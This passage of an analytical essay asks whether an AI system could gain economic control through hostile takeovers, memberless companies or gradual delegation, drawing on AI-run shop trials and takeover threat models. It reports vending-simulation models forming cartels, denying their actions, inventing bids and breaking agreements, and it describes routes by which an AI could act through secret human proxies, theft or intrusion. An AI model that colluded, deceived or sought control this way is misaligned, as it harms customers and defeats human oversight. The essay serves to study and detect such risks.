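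Bargaining also took up all 92 days of Microsoft's bid for Yahoo, the internet company. Microsoft raised its offer from $31 to $33 a share, but Yahoo wanted $37. Microsoft had threatened to nominate its own directors but decided against a long proxy fight. The bid would have lasted longer if Microsoft had been more patient.

A contest that lasts more than a year usually involves a serious competition case, a staggered board or a bidder that chooses to wait. The software company Oracle opened its bid for its competitor PeopleSoft at $16 a share. The US Justice Department sued to stop the purchase in February 2004 and lost in September, and the European Commission cleared it in October. In November, holders of 61% of PeopleSoft's shares tendered at $24, but PeopleSoft's poison pill was still in place. The board agreed to $26.50 in December, only 48 days after Oracle had its approvals.

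A long wait for approvals can hurt a bidder more if shareholders decide after it rather than before. BBVA, a Spanish bank, announced a hostile offer to the shareholders of Sabadell, a smaller rival, on 9 May 2024, after Sabadell's board had rejected a merger. BBVA then had to wait 484 days for approvals before the shareholders could accept. During that time Sabadell's share price rose sharply, and the government said that BBVA would have to run the two banks separately for at least three years. The shareholders then had about a month to decide, and they tendered only about a quarter of the shares. UniCredit collected its acceptances before most of the approvals, so by the time regulators decided, the shareholders who had tendered could no longer respond to a higher share price.

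The longest wait took up 54% of Vodafone's contest, 80% of InBev's, 87% of Oracle's and 91% of BBVA's. Some work went on during these waits. Oracle, for example, changed its price several times while regulators examined the deal, and its board and PeopleSoft's fought in public throughout. But finishing that work sooner would not have let Oracle complete the purchase earlier.

### Decisions and labour

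The length of a contest is a poor measure of how much a bidder has to decide. If UniCredit's board had needed a full day for each of its seven moves, those decisions would have taken less than 1% of the 876 days. The count of moves excludes decisions to carry on as before, and during the waits it chose, UniCredit repeatedly had to decide whether to hold its shares, buy more or sell. Even so, most days in the contest required no decision that changed the bidder's legal position.

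Dates also don't show how much work goes into one move. When Coastal, an American gas company, launched a hostile tender offer for American Natural Resources in March 1985, the public record showed very little preparation. The target asked on Friday 1 March whether a bid was coming, Coastal confirmed that its board had authorised one, and the offer opened on Monday. Coastal held 4.4% of the shares, just under the disclosure threshold.

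By then, according to GAO, 14 banks had agreed to lend $1.6 billion, and 34 institutional investors had promised $600 million through the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert. Coastal planned to contribute only about $75 million of the $2.3 billion it needed. Two of the banks received more than $4 million each for managing the loan, and Drexel stood to earn about 2.5% of the money it raised. The target hired two investment banks, Goldman Sachs and First Boston. All of this work concerned a single bid, which Coastal raised once, from $60 to $65 a share, before winning the company.

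Advisers' fees give a rough idea of the labour in an average deal. Calcagno and colleagues cite a study of 635 acquisitions by US public companies between 1985 and 2004, in which the two sides' financial advisers together received 1.15% of the deal's value. At that rate, the fees on the example bidder's $2.375 billion purchase would be about $27 million. If advisers charged $500 an hour, that would pay for about 55,000 hours of work, or more than 100 people working full time for 13 weeks.

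The real number of hours could be much lower, because investment banks charge largely for success rather than time, but the fees also exclude lawyers, accountants and the companies' own employees. Much of this work happens in parallel, so a hundred people drafting documents, valuing divisions and calling shareholders can do decades of one person's work in a three-month contest.

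## What an AI system would need before it could bid

An AI system could do much of the work of a takeover, such as drafting documents, valuing the target and making calls. But a bidder also has to own shares, disclose its identity, pay for what it buys and find people to sit on the target's board, and an AI system can't do any of this in its own name. How much this limits the system depends on whom it is working for.

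### Three roles

An AI adviser helps a human bidder. It might search for targets, draft filings or suggest a price, while people or their companies buy the shares and sign the documents. An AI manager runs a company with authority that the owners have delegated and can withdraw. With their permission, it could plan a bid and launch it in the company's name. An independent AI seeks control for its own ends, with no human bidder behind it. Most fears of an AI takeover concern this kind of system.

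| What a bidder needs | AI adviser | AI manager | Independent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legal person to hold the shares | The human bidder or its company | The company it runs | A company nobody else controls, or a person willing to act for it |
| A named owner for disclosure and bank checks | The human bidder | The company's owners | Somebody willing to give their name |
| Capital | The bidder's | The company's, up to a limit the owners set | Money it earns, borrows or steals |
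| Directors for the target | People the bidder nominates | People the company nominates | People who will do what it wants |
| Ability | Separate pieces of the work | Running a business for months | The same, with no owner to correct its mistakes |

An AI adviser needs only ability, because the human bidder supplies everything else. An AI manager also needs owners who trust it with their money. An independent AI has to find a substitute for every item in the table.

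### A company without members

Only a legal person can own shares. Legal persons are human beings and organisations, such as companies, that the law allows to own property and sign contracts. US law doesn't count software as a legal person, but Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that software doesn't need that status if it runs a company that has it.

Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, proposed using a limited liability company (LLC). This is a flexible kind of company whose owners, called members, write most of its rules themselves in an operating agreement. His technique has four steps:

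1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain program decides.
3. She transfers the program and the computers it runs on to the company.
4. She leaves, so the company has no members.

If the company survives the last step, it can own shares and sign contracts, and no member remains who could change the agreement. The program has no rights, but the company has to act on its decisions. *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2016) argues that the second step works because an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to any observable state of an algorithm. For example, an agreement could require the company to buy 1,000 shares whenever the program displays the number 1, for whatever reason. *In the Company of Robots* (Bayern, 2021) points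 out that the program doesn't have to be intelligent, so one that tossed a virtual coin could run such a company too.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. The model LLC law that many US states have adopted dissolves a company after 90 days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written about the legal status of autonomous systems, doubts that courts would accept such a reading.

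Other critics expect courts to find some way to stop the arrangement, even if the statutes allow it. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, answers three versions of this objection: that the result is too far outside legal experience, that judges will fear robots taking over the world, and that the law exists to promote human rights. In a post on an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) compares his memberless company with an LLC that has thousands of members who can act only unanimously. Nobody can change the rules of either company in practice, so he sees little reason for the law to accept one and reject the other. But the LLC does have members, so a court can give them orders, and they might manage to agree in an emergency.

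Bayern also argues that one permissive state would be enough. US states generally let a company's home state decide how the company governs itself, so a memberless LLC from one state could probably operate in the others. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, agreed in 2018 that companies run by algorithms were possible, but he considered them dangerous and doubted that states competing for company registrations would stop them. Häusermann's *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems* examines the question under Swiss law. Swiss foundations are already legal persons without members, but they need a governing board and normally answer to a public supervisor.

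An independent AI may not need Bayern's technique. It could pay or persuade one person to set up an ordinary LLC and follow its instructions. That person could later refuse, keep the money or go to the police. The memberless company would avoid these risks.

### Bills against AI personhood

Some US legislators want to rule out legal personhood for AI in advance. North Dakota and Utah passed laws doing so in 2023 and 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring them from owning property, marrying or holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). It was the latest of several bills on AI personhood in 2025, according to Pluribus News' *States want to clarify*.

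Representative Thad Claggett, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 September 2025, and a House committee heard testimony on 21 October and 4 November, according to FastDemocracy's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* (2025). Ungovr, a website that tracks AI legislation, still listed it as in committee in June 2026. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass by the end of 2026, when the legislature's two-year session ends.

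The ban on owning property might not stop Bayern's technique, because the company, not the AI, owns the property. The ban on leadership positions comes closer to stopping it, at least for companies formed in Ohio. That ban could also affect AI managers that answer to human owners, which are far more common than independent AIs.

### Owners, money and directors

A company that reports a stake on Schedule 13D must also name the people who control it. Banks and brokers ask for similar information much earlier, when the company opens an account in the US. They must identify everyone who owns at least 25% of the company and one individual with significant responsibility for running it. A company without members would have no owners to report, but it would still have to name a human manager. If an AI ran the company, that person would be lying to the bank or at least misleading it.

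Bayern observed in a 2014 essay that Bitcoin lets software hold and spend money without a bank. Software could pay for computers or online services this way, but it would still need a broker to buy listed shares.

A bidder also needs a lot of money. A 5% stake in the example company would cost $100 million, and the rest would cost $2.375 billion at $25 a share. Few bidders have that much cash, so most borrow, as Coastal did. An AI that could persuade banks to lend would need far less money of its own, but it would face more questions, including who is responsible for repaying the loan.

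Delaware law requires every director of a corporation to be a human being. A bidder can avoid this rule for itself by using an LLC, which needs no board, but the rule still applies to the target. Delaware law allows a corporation's charter to give the board's powers to someone else, but the existing directors normally have to propose a charter change before shareholders can vote on it. An AI would therefore have to win control through human directors first.

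Those directors might not do what the AI wants, as Air Products found with its three nominees at Airgas. An AI's nominees would also have a strong reason to reconsider if they found out that an AI had chosen them.

### Advising on votes and prices

Investors already use AI to advise them on shareholder votes. In January 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that JPMorgan's asset-management arm had replaced proxy advisers with an internal AI tool, Proxy IQ, for its US votes. The tool analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. The proxy adviser Glass Lewis plans to stop giving clients standard recommendations in 2027 and instead help each apply its own voting policy.

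It is hard to tell how much these tools change results. US funds publish how they voted, but not how much a tool's analysis contributed. Comparing an investor's votes before and after it adopted a tool wouldn't isolate the tool's effect, because the companies, the proposals and the investor's policies also change from year to year.

The effect could be large in a close contest if several investors relied on the same program. The example bidder that stopped at 14.9% needed just over 25 million other votes at the annual meeting. If funds that together held 10 million shares followed the program's recommendation, they could supply about 40% of those votes. Both sides would then have a reason to write their proxy statements for the program as well as for people.

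AI systems have also negotiated prices for people. *Andon Labs lance Pion* describes an Anthropic trial in which the company's AI model, Claude, bought and sold second-hand goods for 69 employees without human intervention. It made 186 deals worth about $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. Anthropic ran four versions of the marketplace in parallel, and the participants couldn't tell that some produced clearly better results than others. A bidder that let an AI bargain for it might likewise not notice that it had overpaid.

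### An AI shopkeeper

The best evidence on AI managers comes from very small businesses. For about a month in the spring of 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system. Employees of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, filled the shelves and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler.

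The shop lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* traces the steepest loss to a large purchase of metal cubes, which Claudius priced below what it had paid. Claudius also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers got the 25% staff discount, Claudius announced it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. A bidder this easily persuaded would have trouble keeping to a maximum price.

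For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. It also made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with losses became rare, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025).

An AI "chief executive" that Anthropic installed above Claudius was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused, and refunds tripled. Anthropic attributes this to both agents running on the same model and so having the same blind spots, which is a reason to doubt that a company could supervise an AI manager just by adding another copy of it.

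Claudius still had no direct access to payments, so a human saw every purchase before it went through. People also had to step in when the agents made mistakes. The two agents planned to make an onion futures contract, which US law has banned since 1958, until an employee told them it was illegal. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

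In another incident, an employee convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the chief executive. Claudius then announced that a staff member called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the project's organisers had to take control back from him. Real companies use independent inspectors to count votes, partly to prevent mistakes like this.

Outsiders did more damage when Anthropic let journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* test a similar vending machine that started with $1,000. The agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. A takeover target's lawyers and bankers would have far stronger reasons than the journalists to look for weaknesses in an AI bidder.

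### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, which allows models to be compared under the same conditions. A model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the site. Suppliers may cheat it or go bankrupt, and customers demand refunds. The run ends early if the model fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

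| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |

These are the four best scores as of September 2026. The most successful models work at a steady rate all year and find good prices by bargaining or changing suppliers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. The best model earns about a quarter of that.

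The record has risen by an average of $822 a month, and at that rate it would take almost five years to reach $63,000. But GPT-6 Astra beat Opus 5's score by about $4,300 within about two months, a gain that would take about five months at the average rate. The record may therefore reach $63,000 sooner than the average rate suggests.

Even the best score is tiny compared with the cost of a takeover. An AI that earned $15,000 a year from each machine would need about 6,700 machines to pay for a 5% stake in the example company after one year. Real machines have earned much less. By August 2025, the seven that Andon Labs had installed in offices had made a little over $14,000 in total sales, before costs, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

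Some models made money in ways that an owner might not want. In a version of the test with competing machines, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and it sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied having done so. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented bids from rival suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Opus 5 also broke 11 agreements with its competitors, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

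Under the instructions, only the final balance counts, so these results may not show how the models would treat real customers. Training can also change the behaviour. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 took part in fewer cartels than earlier models and did not deceive anyone in the runs examined, but also earned less.

### A real shop and a café

In 2026 Andon Labs put AI managers in charge of businesses with rent and wages to pay. It leased a shop in San Francisco for three years at $7,500 a month and gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, $100,000 and a company credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna hired two full-time workers. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. Andon's founders say they want to learn where the technology fails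 and don't expect much profit.

Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a visiting reporter who said that by September, about five months after the launch, the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 and sales were well below the cost of running the AI model. At that rate the money will run out in about seven months, long before the lease ends. The reporter found no other customers and not much worth buying. In August, Luna had dismissed an employee for coming in late, leaving the shop unattended, and charging snacks to the shop's card.

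The remaining clerk calls Luna a "decent manager" and says it is flexible about time off, but he sometimes ignores its instructions. Luna keeps mistaking an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a stray coaster and asking him to pick it up. He says it is almost as if he were running the shop himself, alongside an AI with a checklist.

At Andon's café in Stockholm, an AI agent called Mona arranged an electricity contract and hired baristas. It also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to an Andon post quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

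In September 2026 Andon began offering other companies Pion, the software used to run these businesses. Pion gives agents access to email, telephones, browsers and bank accounts. The businesses were still losing money at the time, according to the Russian-language report *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026). The French report on Pion adds that the shop and the café improved as newer models came out, and that leading models could run the office vending machine at a profit by late 2025.

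### What a 16-hour time horizon measures

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of work by a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 METR put the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it described its June results for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

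Sixteen hours is two days of one person's work, while the advisers' fees on the example company would pay for about 55,000 hours. The gap is smaller than it looks because most of that work consists of short tasks that different people do at the same time. Catching mistakes matters more. If a plan consisted of ten 16-hour tasks in a row and any failure ended it, a model with a 50% chance of completing each task would succeed about once in a thousand tries. If someone caught each failure and the model could redo that task, it would need only two attempts per task on average. A bidder can check a draft as often as it likes before filing it, but if it misses the deadline for nominating directors, it may lose a year.

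METR's tasks are mostly software problems with a clear test of success. None of them requires a model to win over a pension fund or judge whether a hostile board is about to give in.

The time horizon also measures work time, and a model may finish a 16-hour task in far less than 16 hours. It doesn't show whether a model would still be following the same plan after more than two years, the time UniCredit has already spent pursuing Commerzbank. Vending-Bench covers a simulated year, in which each day starts as soon as the model finishes the previous one. Luna has run the same shop for months of real time, with Andon's staff and a clerk available to correct it.

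## How far the takeover timeline applies to AI

Evidence from hostile takeovers suggests that an AI system trying to gain economic power by buying companies would need months for each purchase, even if it did its own work almost instantly. This is an inference from the rules and contests described above, because we found no published work that uses corporate bids as a benchmark for AI takeover. The closest work uses other precedents. *Takeoff and Takeover in the Past and Future*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, draws on historical cases such as Cortés and Pizarro. *Human Indignity* (2018) considers AI-controlled companies that gain power by legal means, with humans as figureheads.

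### Why the comparison might hold

A bidder gains control in steps, and most of these steps give someone a chance to respond. When the Japanese motor maker Nidec bid for Makino, a machine-tool company, Makino used a poison pill. Nidec asked the Tokyo District Court for an injunction, failed to get one and withdrew in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hostile M&A Activity Could Spur Comeback of Takeover Defenses*. A more intelligent bidder might have chosen a better price or an easier target, but it would still have had to wait for the court to rule on any injunction it requested.

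These steps are hard to skip because control of a company depends on other people recognising it. A company's bank follows the directors' instructions because it accepts that shareholders elected them. If an AI system declared itself in charge of Commerzbank, nobody there would have to obey it.

Sceptics of AI takeover scenarios make a similar argument about technology. They say that faster thinking shortens only the thinking part of a job. Somebody still has to test a new drug or weapon after an AI has designed it, and a chip factory still takes years to build.

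### How much time a faster bidder saves

Let *W* be the days of imposed waiting in a contest, *L* the working days that the bidder needs outside those waits, and *s* how many times faster an AI system works than a human team. The length of the contest is then

*T* = *W* + *L*/*s*.

Suppose a takeover involves 240 days of waiting (*W*) and 60 days of work (*L*), so a human team needs 300 days. A system that works ten times as fast needs 246. Even an infinitely fast system needs 240, so speed can save at most 20%. These numbers are illustrative, and speed could save more than 20% if waiting took up a smaller share of the contest.

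In the first stage of Paramount's antitrust review, for example, the law imposed only 25 of the 73 days. A bidder that gathered its documents ten times as fast would have finished that stage in about 30 days, 59% sooner. The formula also leaves out waits that the bidder chooses, which made up more than half of UniCredit's 876 days.

*W* could shrink too, because some imposed waits last as long as officials or judges take to decide, and AI tools might help them work faster. Other waits are fixed, such as the minimum length of a tender offer. In the table, 100 of the 240 days are assumed to be fixed, and the other 140 are assumed to depend on how fast regulators and courts work.

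| | Fixed waits | Regulators and courts | Bidder's work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works at human speed | 100 | 140 | 60 | 300 days |
| Bidder is 10 times faster | 100 | 140 | 6 | 246 days |
| Regulators and courts are also twice as fast | 100 | 70 | 6 | 176 days |
| Regulators and courts are also 10 times faster | 100 | 14 | 6 | 120 days |

In this example, doubling the speed of regulators and courts saves more time than making the bidder ten times faster. Regulators and courts would face pressure to speed up. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues that slow human decisions would severely limit growth in an economy with very capable AI, which gives people a reason to hand those decisions over to AI. Governments can also shorten the fixed periods, as the SEC's staff did for some friendly offers in April 2026, but they can lengthen them too. And a faster regulator can reject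 a bid sooner.

An AI system might gain more by running several bids at once. A human team that made ten of these bids one after another would need 3,000 days, or just over eight years. Ten copies of an AI system could make them all in 246 days. A rich company could hire ten human teams and finish in 300 days, so the AI's main advantage would be that copies cost less than teams.

Ten bids would also raise the chance of winning at least one company. Bidders won 12 of the 32 hostile offers from 1985 that GAO followed. At that rate, ten independent bids would win between three and four companies on average, and the chance of losing all ten would be about 1%. Bids by the same buyer wouldn't be independent, though, because a regulator that became suspicious of one could investigate the rest. Ten bids also need ten times the money, so a bidder that has to use each company it wins to pay for the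 next can't make them all at once.

### Planning for months or handing the plan on

A 246-day takeover contest seems to require an AI system that can stick to a plan for that long. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, has listed conditions an AI must meet before it would seek power in the way people fear, and two of them concern time. First, the AI must care about outcomes far enough ahead for it to gain power and use it. For example, an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into more computers, even if they would help. Second, the AI must behave consistently enough to carry out the plan it has chosen.

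Both conditions differ from METR's time horizon. A model might be able to do days of work but have no goals that concern what happens next month.

A hostile takeover is a hard test of consistency because other people keep changing the situation. Commerzbank's share price rose while UniCredit waited, and the directors Air Products had nominated turned against its offer. Whoever runs the bid has to notice such changes and decide whether the plan still makes sense. Written instructions may not be enough for this unless they include the reasons behind them. An agent that reads "pay no more than $25 a share" can't tell whether to offer $26 after the target reports good results if it doesn't know how the limit was set.

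Most days in a takeover contest require no decision, and organisations already pursue plans that outlast the people who made them. *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* (2012) describes companies as artificial creatures whose lifespan has no fixed limit. A bank can replace its chief executive, its lawyers and its whole takeover team during a bid and still meet the next deadline, because the deadline and the reasons for the bid are written down.

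A series of short-lived AI agents could work in the same way. Each morning a new agent would read the file and check the calendar. If the window for nominating directors closed that week, the agent would prepare the papers and ask a human director of the bidding company to sign them. It would then record what it had done and stop, so no agent would need to remember the day before.

The plan is weakest at the handovers. Suppose there is one a day for 246 days, and a single serious mistake in the file ruins the bid. If each handover is 99% reliable, the plan has an 8% chance of getting through all of them. At 99.9%, the chance is 78%. Fewer handovers would help. So would having agents check the file against outside records, such as the bidder's own public filings, since an error that a later agent can find and correct doesn't do lasting damage.

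The agents must also keep working towards the same goal. An agent can file nomination papers on a scheduled date without caring who wins the vote, but one that has to revise the plan needs to care about the outcome. Carlsmith expects copies of the same model to be more likely than different models to share long-term goals, though he adds that this isn't guaranteed because each copy might want power only for itself. People can also monitor what copies send to each other. The file would contain the whole plan, so anyone who found it could learn what the agents intended.

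A long wait therefore requires a lasting plan, but successive agents can carry it out. It is uncertain whether today's agents could keep following such a plan against organised opposition. Andon's AI-run shop and café had people to correct the agents' mistakes and faced no well-funded opponent.

### Whether an AI would try

An AI that could pursue control of a company might still have no reason to. Carlsmith's framework compares the AI's best way of seizing power with the best thing it could do instead. The comparison depends on the chance of success and on four things about the AI's motives: how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how much it dislikes failure, and how satisfied it is with the alternative. One simple way to combine them is to say that the AI will try if

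*p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*.

Here *p* is the chance of success, *A* the value of the power, *I* the AI's dislike of the path to it, *F* the cost of failure and *S* the value of the alternative. Suppose *A* is 100, *I* is 20, *F* is 50 and *S* is 10. The AI will then try only if *p* is above 46%.

A contest with several steps lowers that chance. If the AI has to get through five steps with a 90% chance at each, it succeeds 59% of the time and the attempt is worthwhile. At 80% each, it succeeds 33% of the time and does better by leaving the company alone. These invented numbers illustrate how takeover rules could discourage an AI that they couldn't reliably stop. Carlsmith calls limiting what an AI can do in this way "option control", and shaping what it wants "motivation control". He points out that societies use both to prevent crime, by making theft difficult and by teaching children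 that it is wrong.

This calculation matters much less for an AI that could easily take over the world in many different ways. Failure would be unlikely, and the AI could choose a method it didn't mind using. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk assumes an AI this powerful. He considers such an AI plausible if capabilities rise very fast, but far from certain, because people would already have slightly weaker AIs to help with defence. An AI this powerful wouldn't need to buy companies, so how long takeover contests last is no guide to how quickly it could gain control.

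Others doubt that AIs would want so much power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals. He says he still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that many AIs would pursue power even if that meant permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad examines a leading informal argument for this and a leading mathematical one, and finds neither strong enough. If an AI manager launched a lawful bid because its owners wanted the company to grow, it would be pursuing power as companies ordinarily do, which would be weak evidence that the AI wanted anything more.

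Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. But the idea may not predict much, because it isn't always possible to rank an agent's options by how much power they give. For example, a bidder that spends $2.375 billion on a takeover gains a company but loses cash that it could have used in many other ways. Whether the company or the cash gives it more power depends on what the bidder wants to do.

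### Bidders that break the rules

Imposed waits are less of an obstacle to a bidder willing to break the law. Musk's late disclosure of his Twitter stake, for example, led to a penalty of 1% of what the SEC said he had saved by the delay. If the only penalty for breaking a rule is a fine after the fact, the rule barely slows a bidder that wants control above all.

Other rules are much harder to break. Breaking the law helps a bidder least when someone else has to accept the result. A company can ignore nominations that arrive after its deadline, and a bidder gains nothing by pretending they were on time. If a bidder closes a purchase before the antitrust review ends, a court can order it to sell the shares.

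An AI system might therefore avoid the takeover process, and the months it takes, by stealing money, blackmailing directors or breaking into a company's computers. Envisioning's *ai takeover* notes that AI agents gained unauthorized access to systems in 2026, including in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Access to a company's computers doesn't give an intruder control of the company, because the owners can lock it out and ask courts to reverse its transactions. But access may be enough for an AI that wants data, money or computing power and can use them before anyone responds.

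A company controlled by an AI could also try to change the rules lawfully. *Human Indignity* warns that such companies could use political influence, which might include lobbying for shorter waits or for more rights for AI systems. The companies would then partly shape the rules that set *W*, which are meant to restrain them.

### From one company to an economy

Controlling one company worth $2 billion isn't the same as controlling an economy, but an owner can use a chain of holding companies to control far more than it could afford to buy. Just over half of the example company costs about $1 billion at the market price. If a holding company owns that stake and nothing else, it is also worth about $1 billion, so just over half of it costs about $500 million and gives control of the same business. Adding a second holding company on top lowers the cost to about $250 million.

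Controlling businesses worth *V* through *n* layers of majority stakes, counting the stake in the businesses themselves, costs about *V*/2<sup>*n*</sup>. With ten layers, less than $1 billion could control businesses worth $1 trillion. But at every layer, other investors have to put up the other half of the money without getting any control, and most would want a discount for that. In the UK and much of the EU, the mandatory-bid rule would also undo most of the saving at any listed company in the chain.

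Growing through takeovers also takes time. Suppose the AI uses the example company to buy another of the same size, then uses both to buy one as big as the two combined, and so on. It needs nine takeovers to grow from $2 billion to about $1 trillion.

| Length of each takeover | Nine rounds |
|---|---|
| 300 days | 7.4 years |
| 246 days | 6.1 years |
| 120 days | 3.0 years |

This is optimistic for the AI, since it assumes that every bid succeeds and that lenders keep lending. Later targets would be much larger than the first, and governments review large deals more closely. An AI that earned money quickly in some other way could skip the early rounds.

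Ownership is already concentrated, so an AI might not need to control many companies. Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, traced who owned 43,060 multinational companies in 2007, directly or through other companies. The network had about 600,000 members and a million ownership links. In their main calculation, they treated a majority shareholder as having full control of a company and its other owners as having none. They then added up the revenue of all the multinationals each owner controlled, directly or indirectly.

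Just 737 owners, 0.6% of the total, held 80% of the control. A core of 147 companies, three quarters of them financial firms, held nearly 40%. The results were similar under the assumption that minority shareholders keep some control.

These figures make a takeover of the world economy look easier than it would be. The researchers had no evidence that the core had ever acted as a single bloc. Many financial firms hold shares for their clients and may not try to run the companies, although the researchers argue that these firms could influence them. Members of the core also held about three quarters of the core's shares, so an outsider could not buy a majority of the whole core unless some members sold. Many members were probably banks, whose supervisors have to approve large shareholders. The data also predate the 2008 financial crisis, so the names and percentages will have changed.

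Concentrated share ownership could matter more if the largest shareholders let AI systems make their decisions. A voting tool that several of them relied on could influence many boards without owning any shares.

### Control without a purchase

Companies might also hand control to AI systems that never tried to get it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition will push companies to do this. Once AI systems make better and faster decisions about investments and suppliers, a company that insists on human approval will lose business to one that doesn't. Each manager who delegates another decision may be acting sensibly, but together they could leave people with little say over the economy.

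The argument also applies beyond companies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that markets mostly serve people because people do the work and spend the money. In the US, workers receive about 60% of the country's income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, markets would be less likely to serve people. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to their citizens, much like some oil-rich states today.

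The same could happen inside the companies that build AI. A chief executive might ask a model for advice on strategy, then follow it more and more often, until the model was in effect running the company while the executive kept the title and signed the documents. *AI Deception* (2023) warns that people nominally in control of AI systems could become figureheads if the systems deceived them.

Takeover timelines don't apply when a board delegates decisions to an AI system. Nobody buys shares, passes a disclosure threshold or replaces a director, so there are no moves in the sense used here and no imposed waits. A board can delegate a decision in an afternoon. It can usually take the decision back just as quickly, whereas a defeated board can't cancel a completed takeover. Taking it back becomes harder once the company has dismissed the people who used to do the work, or if rivals would overtake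 the company while it hired replacements.

One of the two main replies to Kulveit and colleagues is that people would still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper that discusses companies run by AIs, makes this argument. People would keep these formal powers. The disagreement is over whether governments would still use their powers for people's benefit once they no longer depended on people's work and taxes.

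Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the broader criticism that gradual scenarios describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that they include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protests, new laws or a change in public opinion. He thinks history suggests that people would notice what was happening and fight over it.

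Hostile takeovers give Jedlička's criticism some support. Boards, workers, rival companies and governments have all resisted bids, sometimes successfully. But a bid has a date, a named buyer and a group of people who expect to lose by it. Delegating decisions to AI may involve none of these, and the managers best placed to object are often the ones who chose it. People organised against UniCredit because they knew it wanted to buy Commerzbank. They would have had less to organise against if Commerzbank had slowly handed its lending decisions to software.

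### Signs of each route

Each of these routes would leave different evidence, and some of it would be easy to miss.

| Route | Early sign | Who could notice | Why they might miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchase | An antitrust notice or a Schedule 13D | Regulators, the target and investors | The papers may name a person who secretly acts for an AI |
| Many purchases at once | New companies that share a manager, a lender or the wording of their filings | Regulators that compare filings | Each stake may be too small to report |
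| Theft or intrusion | Missing money or unexplained use of accounts | Banks and security staff | The intruder may alter the records |
| Delegation | Managers almost never reject what an AI recommends | The company's own staff | The AI may simply be giving good advice |
| Control inside an AI company | Models set priorities and approve each other's work | Employees | The company may keep its best models to itself |

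The last route worries researchers because little of it would be visible from outside. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which examines how AI companies use their models internally, warns that economic power could build up inside a company unnoticed unless the company had internal checks to detect it. The people or systems in charge could then use that power against elected governments.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring delegation by the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, the amount of money they spend without supervision, and their share of economic output. They also suggest tracking the use of AI in lobbying and financial regulation, since that is where economic power turns into political power. Companies don't normally publish such figures, so a government that wanted them would probably have to make companies report them.

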